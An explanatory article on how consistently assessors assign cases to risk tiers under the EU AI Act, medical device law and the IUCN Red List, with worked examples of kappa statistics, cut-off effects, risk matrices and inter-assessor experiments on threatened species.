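# How consistently AI systems can be assigned to risk tiers

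## Risk tiers for AI, medical devices and threatened species

A risk tier is one of a small set of ordered categories that determine how strictly something is regulated. Regulators use tiers because a tongue depressor doesn't need the same checks as a pacemaker. Medical device law has worked this way since the 1970s. Since 1994 the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) has used numerical criteria to rank species by extinction risk in its Red List. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts AI systems by the danger they pose to health, safety and fundamental rights. In each scheme an assessor, who may be a person or an organisation, decides which tier a case belongs in. The tiers work only if different assessors usually reach the same answer when they apply the same rules to the same case.

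A small change in the data an AI system uses can move it between risk tiers. Software that plans shifts for a chain of shops is probably low-risk under the AI Act if it works only from a forecast of customer numbers, and the company that makes it then has almost no duties. If the software also uses facts about the employees, such as who tends to arrive late, it is probably high-risk, and the company must set up a risk management system and meet several other requirements before selling it. *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026), a study of German AI startups by the appliedAI Institute for Europe, gives shift planning as one example of how hard it is to assign workplace tools to a tier.

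The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, draw the line more precisely. Under the draft, a scheduler that ranks workers by punctuality, no-shows, declined shifts and manager ratings is high-risk. Software that allocates work by the hours workers have marked as free, or by who holds a forklift permit, falls outside the high-risk uses. Some cases are less clear. A scheduler that stops offering Sunday shifts to a worker who has declined the last six could be recording her availability or scoring her behaviour. The draft suggests it is scoring behaviour, since it treats acceptance rates as a behavioural signal and refers to availability "as indicated by workers". But a developer who called the feature "learned availability" could reasonably argue that it records availability.

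### How the AI Act assigns a tier

The Commission usually draws the Act's tiers as a four-level pyramid. The top level is prohibited practices, such as using AI to infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The second is high-risk systems, which companies may sell if they meet the Act's strictest requirements. The third, limited risk, carries transparency duties. For example, a chatbot's maker must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine. Everything else is minimal risk and carries almost no mandatory duties.

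There are two routes into the high-risk tier. The Annex I route takes its name from a list of EU product safety laws on machinery, medical devices, vehicles and other goods. A system enters the high-risk tier this way if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product law also requires an outside body to check the product before sale. The Annex III route depends on a list of uses in eight areas:

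- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment
- essential services and benefits
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Working in one of these areas is not enough, because the system has to match a use on the list. Software that matches office workers with free desks belongs to the workplace, but it matches nothing under employment. (The duties for both routes start later than first planned, in December 2027 for Annex III and August 2028 for Annex I.)

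The system's intended purpose determines the match. The European Commission explains that this is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider is roughly the company that builds the system and puts it on the market. It makes the judgement itself, under the supervision of national authorities. Adding a human reviewer does not change the purpose, so it does not lower the tier on its own.

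Under Article 6(3), a provider may declare a system on the Annex III list not high-risk if it meets any one of four conditions. The first three are that the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already finished, or does preparatory work for an assessment. The fourth is that it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review. A system that profiles people cannot use the exemption. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate such things as people's reliability or performance at work. The European Commission reads the exemption as covering software that finds an interview slot to suit both a recruiter and a candidate. The shift planner that scores punctuality is excluded because it profiles workers.

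One system can also fall under two sets of duties. A chatbot that interviews job applicants and scores their answers is high-risk, and its provider must also tell applicants that they are talking to a machine. The legal scholar Gasiola, in *Rebuilding the pyramid* (2025), concludes from such overlaps that "limited risk" is not a tier, since the transparency duties apply to any system that meets their conditions, at any risk level. He would replace it with a tier for systems exempted from the high-risk category under Article 6(3), because their providers must still document the assessment and register the system. Two lawyers could agree on every duty that an ordinary customer-service chatbot carries but be counted as disagreeing, because one labels it "limited" risk and the other "minimal".

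### How regulators class medical devices

American law sorts medical devices into three classes. Class I covers simple products such as bandages, which mostly reach the market without review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Class II covers products such as infusion pumps and usually requires a 510(k) submission, in which the maker argues that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the US market, called the predicate device. Class III covers products that sustain life or could do serious harm, such as pacemakers, and usually requires premarket approval, for which the maker must supply evidence that the device itself is safe and effective.

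A new kind of device with no predicate goes into class III by default, even if it is harmless. The maker can use the De Novo procedure to ask the FDA to place it in class I or II instead. If the agency agrees, the device can serve as a predicate for later ones. Much of American classification therefore relies on precedent. The FDA has already classified about 1,700 generic types of device, and the assessor's main task is to find the type that fits.

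The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 has four classes, I, IIa, IIb and III, and relies more on general rules. The 22 rules in its Annex VIII are based on factors such as how long a device stays in the body and whether it supplies energy to the patient. The manufacturer applies the rules to the intended purpose it has stated, and if several rules fit one device, the strictest applies. For most class I devices, the manufacturer's own declaration is enough. Devices in class IIa and above must go through a notified body, a private organisation that an EU state has authorised to check products before sale.

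The European device classes also help determine the AI tiers. An AI system that is a medical device becomes high-risk through Annex I when device law requires a notified body to check it, so a dispute over whether some diagnostic software belongs in class I or class IIa is also about its AI Act tier.

### How the Red List ranks species

The Red List has nine categories. Species in three of them, Vulnerable, Endangered and Critically Endangered, count as "threatened". Near Threatened and Least Concern rank below these three, and Extinct in the Wild and Extinct rank above them. Data Deficient is for species about which too little is known to judge, and Not Evaluated is for species that haven't been assessed. Akçakaya, Milner-Gulland and colleagues report in *Three decades of classifying threatened species* (2026) that by 2025 assessors had classified 172,620 species and found 48,646 of them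 threatened.

A species can be classed as threatened under any of five criteria. Criterion A covers how fast a population has shrunk or will shrink. Criterion B covers a small range combined with other signs of risk, such as fragmentation or continuing decline, and C covers a small population that is still declining. Criterion D covers very small populations or ranges, whether or not they are declining, and E is based on the probability of extinction, as estimated by a mathematical model. Each criterion has numerical thresholds.

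| Criterion | Vulnerable | Endangered | Critically Endangered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: fall in population over ten years or three generations, whichever is longer | at least 30% | at least 50% | at least 80% |
| D: number of mature individuals | under 1,000 | under 250 | under 50 |
| E: probability of extinction | at least 10% within 100 years | at least 20% within 20 years or five generations | at least 50% within 10 years or three generations |

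(The thresholds for A are higher if the causes of a past decline are reversible, understood and over.)

A species needs to meet only one criterion, and if it meets several, the highest category decides. For example, a bird's numbers might fall by 45% over three generations, for reasons nobody understands, and then level off at 200 mature individuals. The bird is Vulnerable under criterion A and Endangered under criterion D, so it is listed as Endangered if no other criterion applies. Akçakaya and colleagues defend the rule as suitably cautious, and compare it to an emergency doctor treating a patient's worst symptom instead of averaging them all. But the rule also makes assessments less consistent in a predictable way. Finding the data to apply another criterion can raise a species' category but never lower it, so assessors who look up more data will tend to assign higher categories than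 those who look up less.

### Agreement and accuracy

Consistency is the degree to which different assessors, or one assessor at different times, give the same case the same tier. Statisticians call it reliability and measure it with scores that correct for agreement by chance. Validity is the degree to which the tier reflects the actual risk. A scheme can be consistent without being valid. If a rule made an AI system high-risk whenever its name had an even number of letters, assessors would agree almost perfectly, but the tiers would be unrelated to risk. Poor consistency does limit how valid a scheme's assignments can be, because if a system has one correct tier and two assessors put it in different ones, at least one of them is wrong.

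The Red List has the best evidence of validity among the three schemes, though it is indirect. Later extinctions among listed species are a poor test, because a listing may prompt people to protect the species. Akçakaya and colleagues, nearly all of whom belong to the IUCN's own expert network, point to other tests. In computer simulations, species met the criteria for threatened status long before they went extinct. Applied to historical data, the criteria would have identified the passenger pigeon as threatened well before it vanished from the wild at the end of the nineteenth century. In another test, assessors used data from before the extinctions to classify pairs of related species, one extinct and one surviving. They generally placed the extinct species in high-threat categories and the survivors in low ones, but individual assessments varied a great deal because assessors read the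 same evidence differently.

Lawmakers sometimes have to trade consistency against validity. Gasiola recounts that the Commission's original 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no Article 6(3) exemption, so any system with a listed use was high-risk regardless of context. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, both wanted to allow a judgement about the particular system's risk, and the final text includes a version of this. The change probably improved validity, since a tool that only sorts application forms by school grade no longer has to count as high-risk, but it also gave assessors another judgement to disagree about.

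### Why assessors disagree

Assessors sometimes disagree about the facts, either because they have different information or because they fill gaps in shared information differently. The appliedAI Institute for Europe often found such gaps when it tried to classify startups' products from their websites. One company offered sports clubs and medical clinics software that tracks people's movements from ordinary video. The institute could not tell from the description whether the software could also identify the people, and it left the case unresolved. In principle, it could have settled the factual question by asking the company. Red List assessors can lack information that nobody has, such as the number of frogs in a forest that has never been surveyed.

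Assessors who have all the same facts can still read a term differently. The Red List criteria depend on terms such as "mature individual" and "severely fragmented", which mean different things for a coral and an elephant. The disagreement is starker over the AI Act, where lawyers dispute how a central provision works. The European Commission treats the four conditions for exemption in Article 6(3) as exhaustive, so a system that meets none of them stays high-risk. Gasiola treats them as examples and thinks a provider may justify the exemption on other grounds. The two readings lead to opposite classifications of a harmless system that meets none of the conditions, and more detail about the system would not resolve the difference. The Commission's reading may well prevail in practice, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

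Finally, assessors who agree on the facts and on the meaning of every term can still assign different tiers to a case near a cut-off. Suppose the best estimate of a species' decline is 50%, with anything from 40% to 60% plausible. The threshold for Endangered is 50%, in the middle of that range. Red List assessors may report the whole range of plausible categories, but they must still pick one, and Akçakaya and colleagues note that the choice depends on the assessor's tolerance for risk. The AI Act also has cut-offs, though they are not numerical. A system counts as preparatory if it gives an official general background, such as the relevant legal provisions, but not if it recommends an outcome for the case. The tier changes somewhere between a neutral summary of a file and a summary that makes the answer obvious.

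In real cases these causes are mixed together. Two people who disagree about the shift planner may have different ideas of what data it uses, what "behaviour" means, or how much a ranking must affect someone's hours before it counts as allocating work. Counting disagreements does not separate these causes, which need different remedies. Better documentation helps when facts are missing and clearer guidance helps when terms are disputed, but neither does much for a truly borderline case.

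### What the older schemes can show about AI

The AI Act's high-risk duties have yet to take effect, so there is no long record of official decisions to examine. The records for medical devices and threatened species go back decades and include many cases that were later moved to another tier. The task is also similar, because assessors in those fields must use incomplete descriptions to place complicated cases in one of a few ordered tiers, and their decisions have important consequences.

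The incentives in AI risk tiering are closer to those in medical device classification than to those in Red List assessment. A manufacturer gains from a lower class much as an AI provider gains from a lower tier, and under EU law both write the statement of intended purpose that the decision is based on. Red List assessors are mostly unpaid scientists with no product to sell, so their disagreements give some idea of how much people differ when commercial interest is largely absent.

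The comparison is weakest in what the tiers measure. The Red List uses numerical criteria to assess the risk of a single event, extinction. Device classes depend on written rules about features such as contact with the body, which are less exact but still mostly concern the product. AI tiers depend mainly on descriptions of use. The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, but Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, found no method for calculating it in the official documents, from the 2021 impact assessment to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines. The Commission's 2026 draft largely removes the need for one at this stage, because the provider of a system on the Annex III list checks the four conditions and the bar on profiling without separately estimating how much harm the system might do.

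AI assessors do not necessarily agree less often than Red List assessors, even though their criteria lack numerical thresholds. Almost anyone reading Annex III would classify a tool that ranks job applicants as high-risk, while the population of a rarely seen fish may be uncertain by a factor of ten, which makes a precise threshold little help. How often AI assessors agree depends heavily on how many real systems are as clear as the applicant ranker and how many are as hard to classify as the shift planner. The older schemes provide no estimate of that proportion, but they are better evidence of how disagreements arise and of what happens to a tier when somebody stands to gain from changing it.

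## How agreement is measured and why cut-offs produce disagreement

The simplest measure of consistency is percentage agreement, the share of cases that two assessors put in the same tier. This share can be high even if neither assessor can tell the tiers apart. Two people who each pick 5% of AI systems at random and call them high-risk will agree on about 90% of systems, because both will leave most systems out of the high-risk tier.

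Statisticians therefore correct for chance. Suppose two assessors classify the same 100 systems:

| | Second assessor: high-risk | Second assessor: not high-risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessor: high-risk | 10 | 7 | 17 |
| First assessor: not high-risk | 8 | 75 | 83 |
| Total | 18 | 82 | 100 |

They agree on 85 systems. The first assessor calls 17% of systems high-risk and the second 18%. If they gave out labels at random at those rates, both would say "high-risk" for about 3% of systems (0.17 × 0.18) and "not high-risk" for about 68% (0.83 × 0.82), so they would agree 71% of the time. Cohen's kappa is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement:

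(0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) ≈ 0.48

The assessors' agreement was just under halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. Fleiss' kappa is a similar statistic for more than two assessors.

Ordinary kappa treats a disagreement between minimal and limited risk the same as one between minimal risk and prohibited. Weighted kappa gives partial credit when ratings are close. On a four-tier scale, linear weights make a one-tier disagreement a third as serious as a three-tier disagreement, and quadratic weights make it a ninth as serious. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), raters scored 20 AI models that work with geographic data and disagreed most about how easy the models were to access and deploy. Those ratings never differed by more than one level, so the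 quadratic-weighted kappa was still 0.91.

However, near misses can matter in law. Under the AI Act, moving from limited to high risk adds far more duties than moving from minimal to limited, but the standard weights treat both steps equally. A high weighted kappa could therefore hide frequent disagreement at the one boundary companies care about.

Krippendorff's alpha is instead one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For the 100 systems above, it is also about 0.48. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) explains that alpha works for any number of assessors, allows for missing ratings and can take account of how far apart two ratings are, which can make a noticeable difference. In one of the paper's examples, four observers rate 12 items on a five-point scale, and alpha is 0.74 if all disagreements count equally but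 0.82 if the points are treated as ranks.

### What counts as good agreement

Researchers often describe these numbers in words. The most common scheme, from Landis and Koch, calls a kappa from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and one from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", so the two assessors above would have "moderate" agreement. *The Clinical Usefulness of Tuberculin Skin Test versus Interferon-Gamma Release Assays*, for example, applies this scheme to medical tests. Krippendorff is stricter about alpha. Statistics How To's *Krippendorff’s Alpha Reliability Estimate* quotes his advice to require at least 0.8, with 0.667 as the lowest limit for even tentative conclusions. The same assessors fall well short of that standard, and the five-point example passes or fails depending on how one measures distance.

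These labels are conventions. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) calls the cut-offs "somewhat arbitrary" and points out that a kappa of 0.18 is "slight" on one scale and "poor" on two others. None of the scales considers how serious an error would be. A kappa of 0.6 might be fine for deciding which products an inspector should look at first, but unacceptable for deciding which ones can skip inspection.

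### Why rare tiers lower kappa

Kappa also depends on how common each tier is. Suppose the two assessors still disagree on 15 systems out of 100, but agree that 42 are high-risk and 43 are not. Kappa rises from 0.48 to 0.70. If they instead agree that only two are high-risk and 83 are not, it falls to 0.13. When nearly every system belongs in one tier, chance alone produces a lot of agreement. This leaves little room for agreement beyond chance, so each disagreement lowers kappa more.

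Kowalska and colleagues show this with real data from two veterinary ophthalmologists, who examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and decided whether each dog was fit to breed. They agreed on 53 dogs (88%), but both rejected only one, and kappa was 0.18. When the researchers artificially rebalanced the agreed cases to 27 acceptances and 26 rejections, kappa rose to 0.77. However, a rare tier doesn't lower kappa if the assessors almost never disagree. Rejections were also rare among the right eyes, but the examiners disagreed on just one of 58, and kappa was 0.91.

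On one attribute in *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?*, kappa was zero even though raters agreed on 13 of 14 models. Kappa is zero whenever one rater gives every case the same label, because the observed agreement then equals the agreement expected by chance.

Statisticians disagree about whether this is a defect. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* describes the complaint that two experts may both call most cases negative because most cases are negative, yet kappa discounts that agreement as chance. Gwet has proposed a different correction for chance that avoids most of the problem. But *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) quotes Kraemer and colleagues, who say that high reliability is very hard to achieve when the cases are all alike. If a sample contains almost no high-risk systems, it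 provides little evidence that the assessors could recognise one.

For risk tiers, Kraemer's side seems more persuasive. The aim is usually to find the high-risk systems, and in the example of 100 systems, the two assessors flagged 25 between them but agreed on only ten, which is not apparent from the overall agreement of 85%. It also helps to calculate agreement separately for each tier, as Kowalska and colleagues recommend. This is twice the number of systems that both assessors put in the tier, divided by the total number of times the two assessors used it. Agreement is then 57% for high-risk systems (20 out of 35) and 91% for the rest.

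Kappas from different studies are therefore hard to compare, as *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns. The same assessors could get a lower kappa on a random sample of AI products than on a sample with equal numbers from each tier, even if their skill had not changed.

### Cases near a cut-off

The mix of easy and hard cases matters at least as much. Suppose every system has a true risk score, and any system that scores 50 or more is high-risk. Each assessor's estimate of the score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds of estimates are within 10 points of the true score. If each assessor has a probability *p* of rating a system "high-risk", the probability that two assessors disagree is 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*).

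| True score | Chance that an assessor says "high-risk" | Chance that two assessors disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 50% |
| 60 | 84% | 27% |
| 70 | 98% | 4% |
| 80 | 99.9% | 0.3% |

The assessors are equally skilled in every row. They disagree half the time about a system at the cut-off and almost never about one 30 points away from it.

A scheme's measured consistency therefore depends heavily on which cases researchers choose. If half the test cases have a true score of 50 and the rest are split evenly between 20 and 80, the assessors will agree about 75% of the time, with a kappa of 0.5. If only a tenth of the cases are at 50, they will agree about 95% of the time, with a kappa of 0.9. Testing a scheme on interesting cases will make it look less consistent than it is in everyday use, and using textbook examples will make it look more consistent.

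Halving the size of assessors' errors cuts disagreement about a system with a score of 60 from 27% to under 5%, but assessors still disagree half the time about a system exactly at the cut-off of 50. Moving the cut-off makes different cases borderline, and adding tiers creates more cut-offs. The Red List's methods for handling uncertain data have the same limit, since each assessment must end in a single category.

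AI systems don't come with true risk scores, and many cut-offs are also vague. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, gives an example from a car safety standard that requires engineers to rate how often a dangerous situation arises. One rank is for situations that most drivers meet a few times a year, and the next is for those that an average driver meets once a month or more. It isn't clear where a situation that arises every two months belongs. Krisper says that in a borderline case, a lower score can move a product from the strictest safety level to the next one down and halve the work of developing it.

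The model also assumes that assessors' errors are independent. Two assessors who rely on the same misleading sales brochure will tend to make the same mistake, so they will agree more often than the model predicts without being more accurate.

### Rules that combine several answers

Most schemes ask several questions rather than for one score. Suppose a tier depends on five yes/no questions, and two assessors agree on each one 90% of the time. If agreement on each question is independent of agreement on the others, all five answers will match only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Different answers can still lead to the same tier, so the assessors will agree on the tier at least 59% of the time, and often more. How much more depends on how the rule combines the answers. In a decision tree, such as those researchers have tested for the AI Act, a single disagreement near the top can send two assessors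 down different branches.

The Red List's rule, under which meeting any one criterion is enough, can by contrast turn small disagreements about each criterion into larger disagreements about the tier. Suppose any one of five criteria puts a case in the top tier, and for each criterion an assessor wrongly judges that 5% of low-risk cases meet it. If the mistakes are independent, the assessor will put 23% of low-risk cases in the top tier. Two such assessors would disagree about the tier for about 35% of low-risk cases, even though they would disagree about any single criterion for less than 10% of them.

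A rule that required all five criteria would almost eliminate these false alarms, but it would miss more high-risk cases. If assessors missed each criterion in 5% of high-risk cases, they would wrongly assign 23% of those cases to a lower tier.

Under Article 6(3) of the AI Act, meeting any one of four conditions can exempt a system, so this rule moves systems to a lower tier instead of a higher one. With the same 5% error rate for each condition, providers would wrongly exempt about 19% of the systems that meet none of them. These percentages are probably too high for real assessors, because someone who reads one condition generously will probably read the others generously too, which concentrates the errors in fewer systems.

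### Risk matrices

Many organisations assign tiers with a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. An assessor rates a hazard on both scales and reads the tier from the cell where the two ratings meet. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than 10%.

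A matrix can even rank hazards in the wrong order. Krisper retells one of Cox's examples, in which one fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the highest frequency rating, and the second leak would rank as the higher risk because each spill is more severe. But the first leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much.

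The problem is worst when severe events are rare and mild ones are common, as is often the case. Suppose likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1, with anything above 0.5 counting as "high", and risk is likelihood multiplied by severity. A simple matrix rates a hazard as low-risk if both ratings are low and medium-risk if one of them is high. If the likelihood and severity of each hazard add up to 0.75, every hazard rated medium-risk is less risky than every hazard rated low-risk. For example, a hazard with a likelihood of 0.65 and a severity of 0.1 is rated medium-risk, with a product of 0.065, while one with 0.375 on both scales is rated low-risk, with a product of 0.14. A decision-maker who had to pick the larger of two such risks would do better choosing at random than using the matrix.

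Better design can prevent some of these errors but not all. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (Eight to Late, 2009) explains why. Hazards of equal risk lie along a curve, while the edges of the cells are straight, so some equal risks must end up in different tiers. Cox therefore set a lower standard, that every hazard in the top tier should be riskier than every hazard in the bottom tier. This still rules out any matrix in which a top-tier cell shares an edge with a bottom-tier cell, so there must be at least three tiers. With two further modest conditions, only one arrangement of three tiers is possible on a three-by-three grid. The lowest tier fills the left column and bottom row, the highest tier fills the top right cell, and the middle tier fills the rest.

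These are mostly problems of validity, since two assessors could use a badly designed matrix in the same way. But Cox also argued that different users can reach opposite ratings of the same risk, because they have to interpret the scales themselves. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* gives the example of a fire, which might harm nobody or kill several people, so the assessor has to choose which outcome to rate. Assessors can also split one accident into several, each of which then looks less likely.

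Some evidence suggests that these disagreements are hard to remove. *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices* (Ball and Watt, 2013) studied ratings of hazards in public leisure activities and found that assessors could give the same hazard vastly different ratings, which remained widely scattered even after long reflection and learning. Ball and Watt attribute this to differences in beliefs and worldviews, which, unlike the random errors in the model above, don't average out. Clearer presentation may help with simpler misunderstandings. In two online experiments with 2,699 people in total, *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) found that people understood a matrix better when the labels on its scales rose as steeply as the quantities they stood for. However, the experiments only tested how well people read a finished matrix and didn't test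 whether they would rate hazards alike.

### Are coarse tiers still useful?

Defenders of risk matrices usually say they are meant for triage. The UK Ministry of Defence recommends using a matrix early in a project as a "coarse sift" to decide which safety issues need closer study. It accepts that risks within a single cell can differ by a factor of 100, and says that a matrix should not be the only method for complex or high-consequence issues. For triage, a matrix mainly has to separate very large risks from very small ones.

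*Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) tested Cox's warning on Canadian data about 12 infections that blood transfusions can spread. The more severe infections were generally rarer, so a matrix should have been at its least reliable. The low tier covered a thousandfold range of risk, but the matrix still correctly separated the low risks from the medium ones. The researchers could produce a reversal only by adding hypothetical infections based on the pattern in the data. However, the real data contained too few large risks for a full test. The researchers concluded that people should use matrices to inform decisions but not to make them.

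That advice is harder to follow when the law attaches duties to a tier. The AI Act resembles triage in that providers of high-risk systems must then study the risks in more detail, though it doesn't use a matrix to classify individual systems. Triage works well if a later stage catches the mistakes. A harmless system placed in the high-risk tier will at least be examined more closely, though at some cost to its provider. If a provider wrongly exempts a dangerous system, that closer examination may not happen unless a national authority happens to check.

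## Experiments in which assessors classify the same species

The Red List's numerical criteria were supposed to give "consistent results independent of the assessor", according to an information paper from CITES, the convention on international trade in endangered species. Researchers have tested this by asking several people to classify the same species. Other studies have kept the data or the assessor the same and changed something else, which helps separate the causes of disagreement.

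### Identical information, different tiers

In *The Consistency of Extinction Risk Classification Protocols* (2005), Regan, Burgman and colleagues gave 18 assessors the same information about 13 species. The assessors used it to estimate everything that three sets of rules required: the Red List criteria, the system of the conservation network NatureServe, and one from Florida's wildlife agency.

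Under all three sets of rules, several species ranged from low to high risk depending on who assessed them. Assessors tended to agree on which species belonged in the highest-risk category (50–70%) and the lowest (20–40%), but they agreed poorly on the categories in between. The pattern is more informative than the exact figures, because 20–40% seems low for a category on which people "tended to agree", and these percentages can't be compared directly with kappas.

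Regan and colleagues note that before assessors apply any threshold, they have to choose estimates for inherently uncertain quantities, and that people then usually treat those estimates as exact. Suppose the notes describe a lizard with about 2,000 adults, whose forest has shrunk by half over three generations. An assessor who assumes that the lizards declined in proportion to the forest will infer a 50% decline and list the species as Endangered under criterion A. A second assessor, who thinks the lizards live just as well in scrub, will infer almost no decline. Two thousand adults is too many for criterion D, so this assessor could list the species as Least Concern if no other criterion applies.

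This kind of inference is a normal part of Red List work. Akçakaya and colleagues explain that assessors without population counts may use changes in habitat to apply criterion A, and that they have done this for many forest species using satellite data on deforestation. Even when a threshold is precise, two assessors can draw different inferences about whether a species meets it. An assessor under the AI Act has to make a similar inference when deciding from a product description whether the software profiles people.

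The model of cut-offs roughly predicts the weak agreement in the middle, because species in a middle tier can be misplaced in either direction. A bird with ten adults stays Critically Endangered under criterion D even if an assessor triples the estimate, because the threshold is 50. A bird with 200 adults is Endangered, but an estimate of 300 would make it Vulnerable and one of 40 would make it Critically Endangered.

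### Later tests and published listings

Some later studies report better agreement, but on a less demanding measure. In *A multiscale natural community and species-level vulnerability assessment of the Gulf Coast* (2018), 27 assessors scored the vulnerability of natural communities and 48 scored species. All but two of the community assessors, and all of the species assessors, had scores within the 95% confidence interval around the mean. The researchers credited standard reference material and detailed instructions. However, the result mainly shows that few assessors were unusually harsh or lenient overall, since two people can have the same average score and disagree about every species. *A simple, sufficient, and consistent method to score the status of threats*, which covers species protected under US law, calls its own repeatability test promising but concludes that assessors would need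 thorough training.

Published Red List assessments also go through checks that a lone assessor's work in an experiment does not. For the global amphibian assessment, *Ongoing declines for the world's amphibians in the face of emerging threats* describes how a team member looked for species with very similar data but different categories, and went back to the contributors about any they found. An independent reviewer then checked how the assessors had applied the criteria. The experiment with 18 assessors therefore probably overstates how inconsistent published listings are. However, these checks compare one species with another, so they don't show whether a second team would have reached the same categories from the same evidence.

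### Identical risk estimates without cut-offs

Assessors can disagree even when they don't have to estimate the risk. The US Endangered Species Act defines an endangered species as one in danger of extinction in all or a significant portion of its range, and a threatened species as one likely to become endangered in the foreseeable future. It gives no numbers for either. Regan, Taylor and colleagues (2009) tried to develop numerical criteria in *Developing a Structure for Quantitative Listing Criteria*. Eight members of the project's working group sorted 20 species into endangered, threatened or "not warranted", which means no listing. They all saw the same curves showing each species' probability of extinction over time, along with its population size, lifespan and main threats.

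| Species | Extinction within 100 years | Extinction within 300 years | Votes: endangered | Votes: threatened | Votes: not warranted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snake | 100% | 100% | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Sparrow | 22% | 73% | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Songbird | 5% | 8% | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Newt | 0% | 93% | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Desert lizard | under 0.1% | 2% | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The eight scientists were unanimous on five of the 20 species, but on four others their votes covered all three tiers. The full set of votes implies that two scientists picked at random would agree on a species 66% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.49. Agreement was again lowest for the middle tier. If one scientist called a species "threatened", another would do the same 48% of the time, compared with 70% for "endangered" and 78% for "not warranted".

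The songbird and newt cases suggest what the assessors disagreed about. Only 30 male songbirds were left, but the species' modelled extinction risk was low even over 300 years. Half the group still called it endangered, perhaps because they distrusted the model or thought such a small population deserved protection regardless of the modelled risk. The newt would almost certainly be extinct in 300 years, but nearly everyone thought this was too far off to justify a listing.

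Some scientists were also much stricter than others. One classified 14 of the 20 species as endangered, and another only four. When assessors differ this much, a panel's result also depends on who is on it.

The working group set numerical cut-offs using the species on which members largely agreed, but a wide range of cut-offs fitted those species. In another round, the group redefined extinction as a fall to 50 mature individuals. Any cut-off for "endangered" from a 10% to a 40% chance of this within 50 years would have classified the agreed species correctly, so people could agree on all of these species and still have very different ideas of where the line should be. The group used 10% for its tests.

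Regan, Taylor and colleagues then tested candidate rules on simulated species chosen to be difficult to classify. In one test, with fixed cut-offs and very good data, the rule correctly classified 82% of the endangered species and put the other 18% one tier too low. Numerical cut-offs can remove disagreement about where one tier ends and the next begins, but some borderline cases will still be put in the wrong tier because the data are never perfect.

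### Which animals count as wild?

Experts who agree on how many animals there are can also disagree about which ones to count. The Red List measures the risk to wild populations, and *Ambiguity in guideline definitions introduces assessor bias and influences consistency* (Hayward, Child and colleagues, 2015) describes how assessors differed on whether to count animals in fenced reserves. Some Australian assessors left out mammals in large fenced reserves because they didn't consider these populations self-sustaining. South African assessors included fenced reserves, and New Zealand counted similar populations in its national assessments.

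Most of the Australian populations persist and grow without extra food, which suggests that they are wild. But they would decline quickly if nobody repaired the fences and removed any predators that got in. The 2014 Red List guidelines addressed this by excluding populations that would die out within ten years without "intensive" management, such as providing most of the animals' food or regularly adding captive-bred animals. They allowed fences that keep out invasive predators. Hayward and colleagues objected that the guidelines still didn't specify how often counted as "regularly".

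The choice of which populations to count can move a species by several tiers. The bontebok, a South African antelope, could be Endangered or Least Concern depending on which fenced populations the assessors included. Some of these populations may be intensively managed or have interbred with other antelopes. Assessors also disagreed about whether to count animals outside the bontebok's historical range of about 10,400 square kilometres. Including similar habitat nearby would more than double the area.

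Assessors of the black wildebeest disagreed mainly about hybrids. There were about 25,000 animals, but many herds might have interbred with blue wildebeest. The species would be Vulnerable if assessors counted only the herds known to be pure, which had fewer than 1,000 mature individuals, and Least Concern if they also counted all or most of the others. Better genetic tests might help resolve this, but better population counts wouldn't.

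Hayward and colleagues reviewed selected cases instead of running an experiment, so their paper can't show how common such disputes are. They also think some of the disagreement was deliberate, since a species' status can affect trade in it. Still, their examples show that even an exact threshold, such as 1,000 mature individuals, can give different answers if assessors disagree about what counts as a "wild" animal or a "pure" herd. Akçakaya and colleagues report 16 updates to the guidelines since 2001, many of them to deal with ambiguities or weaknesses in the criteria.

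### Different rules for the same species

In *Correlations among Extinction Risks Assessed by Different Systems of Threatened Species Categorization*, O'Grady, Burgman and colleagues (2004) compared the rules of the three systems used in the experiment with 18 assessors. They applied each system to 55 species and populations, mostly mammals and birds. One researcher prepared all the data so that differences between assessors wouldn't affect the comparison. Software applied the Red List and Florida rules, while two experts applied NatureServe's.

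The classification systems produced related but different rankings, with rank correlations of 0.58 to 0.69 (1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship). Their rankings matched more closely for the species in greatest danger. Of the 34 species that were Critically Endangered under the Red List criteria, 32 were also in NatureServe's highest risk category.

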